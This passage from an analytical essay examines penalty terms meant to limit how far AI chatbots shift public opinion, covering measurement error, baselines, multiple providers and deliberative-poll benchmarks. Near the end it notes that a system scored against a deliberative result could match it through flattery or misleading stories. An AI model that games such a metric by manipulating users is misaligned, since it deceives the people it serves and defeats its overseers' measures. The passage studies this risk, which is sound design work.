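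A linked record would show exchange of 100 on each question, but it could show the same amount if people had traded places without forming two camps. The designer would need another term for the correlation between the answers, and the number of correlations grows quickly with the number of questions. The 65 policy questions in the chatbot study by Hewitt and colleagues form 2,080 pairs. Mariano and Frasca let opinions on one topic influence opinions on another, but their penalties treat each topic separately, with no term for this kind of sorting.

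Several providers can also produce a large combined shift that none of them measures. Suppose people use three assistants, each from a different provider, and each assistant raises their opinions by 0.5 points. If the effects add up, opinions rise 1.5 points. Each provider compares its users with people who don't use its product but still use the other two, so it detects a shift of only 0.5. With a weight of 20, the three penalties total $3 \times 20 \times 0.5^2 = 15$, while a penalty on the combined shift would be $20 \times 1.5^2 = 45$.

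Providers can together polarize the public without any of them detecting it. If the users of one app all start at 40 and move to 39, and the users of another all start at 60 and move to 61, each provider sees its own users all shift by one point in the same direction. The wider gap between the two groups appears only in the pooled histogram. Providers could share histograms to reveal it, but to measure the combined effect of products that people use together, they would also need a control group that uses none of them.

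### Errors that look like change

Measurement error can greatly inflate the exchange term. Suppose a survey misreads each person's opinion by an independent error with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the designer surveys the same people twice. If nobody's opinion moves, the average squared difference between the two readings is $7^2 + 7^2 = 98$. Leaving aside small sampling differences, the two measured histograms are the same, so the split assigns the whole 98 to exchange. That is more than the hybrid score of any of the five patterns, including the one in which 20 people moved 50 points. It would also exceed any reasonable cap on exchange, even if the designer switched the system off.

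Error affects the other parts much less. With 1,000 users, it adds only about 0.1 to the squared shift of the average, or 2 after multiplying by a weight of 20. Error can also move real change from one part to another. In pattern C, 7 points of error blur the two groups enough to reduce the measured change of shape from 1 to about 0.77, and the missing quarter is counted as exchange.

A designer who knows the size of the error can subtract 98. But if the error's standard deviation is 7.35 instead of 7, the correction leaves about 10 points of false exchange, half the true exchange in pattern B. A control group gives a better estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, chance variation in the difference between the groups would be about 6, so the 20 points in pattern B would be detectable, but a much smaller amount of exchange would not.

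Errors in the baseline are harder to deal with when they are the same for everyone. Suppose a learned model like the one that Carroll and colleagues use predicts that everyone's opinion would have risen 1 point without the system, when in fact it would have stayed the same. The system's payoff from a common nudge of $e$ points is then

$$2e - w_m(e-1)^2$$

and the best nudge is $1 + 1/w_m$. With a weight of 20, the system moves everyone up 1.05 points. Without the error, it would have moved them 0.05. The heavy weight removes most of the nudge that the system wants to make, but it also pushes opinions toward the model's mistake. Simulating more users wouldn't help.

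Part of the solution is to use the model only for exchange, since the other components don't need individual baselines. A randomized control group is enough to measure the shift of the average and the change of shape, but only after somebody has started using the system. Carroll and colleagues want to estimate the effects before release, which requires a model.

### When persuasion is good

All these penalties apply to good persuasion as well as bad, and a hybrid may make the problem worse. Suppose most people wrongly believe that the government would keep the money from a carbon tax, when the law would return it to households. A chatbot explains this, and everyone's support rises 5 points. With a weight of 20 on the average, the penalty is $20 \times 5^2 = 500$. Another chatbot misinforms its users, moving each of them 5 points in a random direction. If their opinions follow a bell curve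 with a standard deviation of 20, nearly all of the change is exchange, and the penalty is only about 25. Accurate information often moves people in the same direction, which is the kind of change the hybrid penalizes most heavily.

The recommenders by Mariano and Frasca have a related problem. One of their terms penalizes recommendations far from a user's current opinion. It is meant to avoid jarring recommendations, but it also penalizes showing people a good argument for the other side.

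One reply is that the designer could compare users with people who have deliberated, rather than with people who don't use the system. Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI influence because people can agree that the process is fair without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants get balanced material, hear from people who disagree with them, and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. If deliberation raises support for a carbon tax by 5 points, a chatbot that raises it by the same amount would incur no penalty for the change in average opinion.

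This baseline can also make a penalty stricter. After chatbot conversations about US politics, the standard deviation rose by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, if the rise is real. Compared with the fall in the deliberative polls, the difference is 2.4 points. Because the penalty squares this difference, the part that comes from spread is almost five times as large as it would be with a baseline of no change.

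The reply works only for the average and the shape of the distribution. The people in a deliberative poll are not the chatbot's users, so the poll can't show what a particular user would have thought after deliberating. For exchange, where people trade places within the distribution, the designer could at most set an allowance based on how much the poll participants did so.

Precision is another difficulty, since the four polls had between 393 and 962 American participants. If individual changes in a poll have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift among 523 people has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A hybrid meant to limit common nudges to 0.05 points would then use a baseline that could easily be off by a full point, and the same error would affect everyone. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other topics, because the relevant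 facts had changed since the last poll.

A more serious objection is that a penalty for departing from the deliberative result gives the system an incentive to produce that result by any means available. If deliberation moved people 5 points, the system could move its users 5 points with flattery or a misleading story and incur no penalty. Hewitt and colleagues say they do not propose their benchmark as a training target, partly because a model can match the outcome of deliberation through a very different process. They add that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for instance by giving them information the poll's participants never saw, and that penalizing the model for the difference would be wrong.

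A designer could reduce the pressure by penalizing only shifts outside the range between no change and the deliberative result. This penalty would give a chatbot no incentive to move anybody, but would let it move people as far as deliberation does, even by bad methods. Hewitt and colleagues instead recommend investigating large departures one at a time, to find out how the model and the poll each changed people's minds. They would be especially concerned about departures that benefit the company that made the model.
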